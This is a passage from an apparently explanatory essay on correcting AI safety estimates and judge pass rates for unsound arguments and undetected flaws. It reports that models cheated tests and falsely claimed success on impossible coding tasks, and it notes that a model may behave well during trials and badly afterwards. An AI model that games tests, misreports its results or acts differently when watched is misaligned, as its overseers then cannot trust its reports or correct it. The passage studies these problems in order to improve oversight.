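Suppose a laboratory's safety argument puts the risk from a new AI model at 0.1 per cent, but there is a 5 per cent chance that the argument is unsound, in which case the risk is 10 per cent. The total risk is then 0.95 × 0.1 per cent plus 0.05 × 10 per cent, or about 0.6 per cent. That is about six times the original figure, and more than four-fifths of it comes from the possibility that the argument is unsound.

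This affects where further work should go. If the laboratory refined its argument until it gave a risk of 0.001 per cent, the total would still be about 0.5 per cent. Halving the chance that the argument is unsound would lower the total to about 0.35 per cent. Splitting the question into more parts and checking each more carefully could reduce either the risk the argument gives or the chance that it is unsound, but this helps much less if all the parts rest on one doubtful theory, as in the earlier example of ten papers about scheming.

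An unsound argument can still have a true conclusion, so the risk when the argument is unsound is 10 per cent rather than 100. The overseer has to estimate that 10 per cent from whatever else they know about similar systems. The 5 per cent chance that the argument is unsound could come from a record of earlier arguments, much as an uplift comes from a record of earlier budgets. If 5 of 100 arguments that passed the same review later proved unsound, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 11 per cent, and the total risk would then be roughly 0.3 to 1.2 per cent. No laboratory has such a record for advanced AI, so for now overseers must use their own judgement for these figures, and an optimistic overseer could set them too low.

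The correction doesn't always raise the risk. If an argument put the risk at 50 per cent, with everything else unchanged, the corrected total would be 48 per cent. The correction matters most for very small risk estimates, which a laboratory needs to show that a model is safe.

### Flaws unlike the known ones

Cases with known answers are probably easier than the cases that matter, because somebody has already settled them. Bowkis and colleagues note that AI models misbehave more as tasks get harder. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29 per cent of its attempts. A model's error rate on tasks it can do would be a poor guide to its behaviour on impossible ones.

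The corrected average may hide the fact that a judge accepts natural flaws more often than planted ones. Suppose a judge accepts 96 per cent of correct work and 10 per cent of work with planted flaws, and passes 90 per cent of a batch. The correction formula then puts the share of correct work at 93 per cent. If the judge really accepts 40 per cent of work with natural flaws, the true share is 89 per cent, close to the estimate. But 4.8 per cent of the accepted work is flawed, six times the 0.8 per cent that the formula implies.

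Training makes the mismatch worse. Suppose a model makes careless and subtle mistakes equally often, and its overseer misses 5 per cent of the careless ones and 60 per cent of the subtle ones, or about 33 per cent overall. If training removes exactly the kinds of mistake she catches, 5 of every 100 careless mistakes and 60 of every 100 subtle ones remain. She would then miss about 56 per cent of the remaining mistakes, although her judgement hasn't changed, so a correction estimated before training would be far too small. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend comparing a judge with a reference on work the system produced after training, which means collecting new known cases each time.

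Even an accurate correction doesn't show which items are flawed. In the first example, the overseer can work out that 214 of the 900 accepted pieces are incorrect, but not which ones. A transport ministry has less need to know which estimates are wrong, because savings on some railways can pay for overruns on others, but a sound safety argument for one AI model can't make up for an unsound argument for another. So a corrected pass rate is more useful for comparing review methods or deciding how many extra checks to run than for approving a single system.

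### Second attempts

Planners and scientists learn from estimates that turn out wrong, but Bowkis and colleagues warned that AI safety can't count on this. The harm from a wrong assessment might be impossible to undo. Planners can add a first overrun to the reference class for later projects, but a bad enough failure of oversight might leave nobody able to use the record. This is the best reason to think that corrections in oversight will remain weaker than those in planning.

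This method applies only to some decisions, though. A laboratory can release a model to a few users, keep the old one available, and withdraw the new one if something goes wrong. It can also restrict what an AI agent may do until the agent has a track record. Each mistake found this way becomes a known case of the most relevant kind. The method doesn't catch a model that behaves well during the trial and badly afterwards, or flaws that never become visible.

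In an essay on automating alignment research, Carlsmith is more hopeful than Bowkis and colleagues about how far such learning can go. He argues that much of that research resembles ordinary science, which people have a fairly good record of evaluating. AI systems could begin with questions that experiments or formal proofs can settle, then use what they learn to test methods of oversight for questions that depend on human judgement. Bowkis and colleagues reply in effect that even routine experiments involve judgement, such as which behaviours to look for and how to interpret the results. They also point out that researchers can currently test their methods reliably only on models weaker than people. Carlsmith's plan would still produce the records needed for a correction, although they might not apply to much stronger systems.

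A rough correction can be enough when a cautious option is available. Suppose the overseer in the first example would put the AI's work into general use if at least 90 per cent of it was correct, and would otherwise use it only on trial. The judge's raw pass rate just meets that standard. Correcting it with 200 known cases puts the share of correct work between about 54 and 89 per cent. That range is too wide to show how good the work is, but all of it is below 90, so the overseer should choose the trial if the judge's error rates on the known cases apply to the new work.
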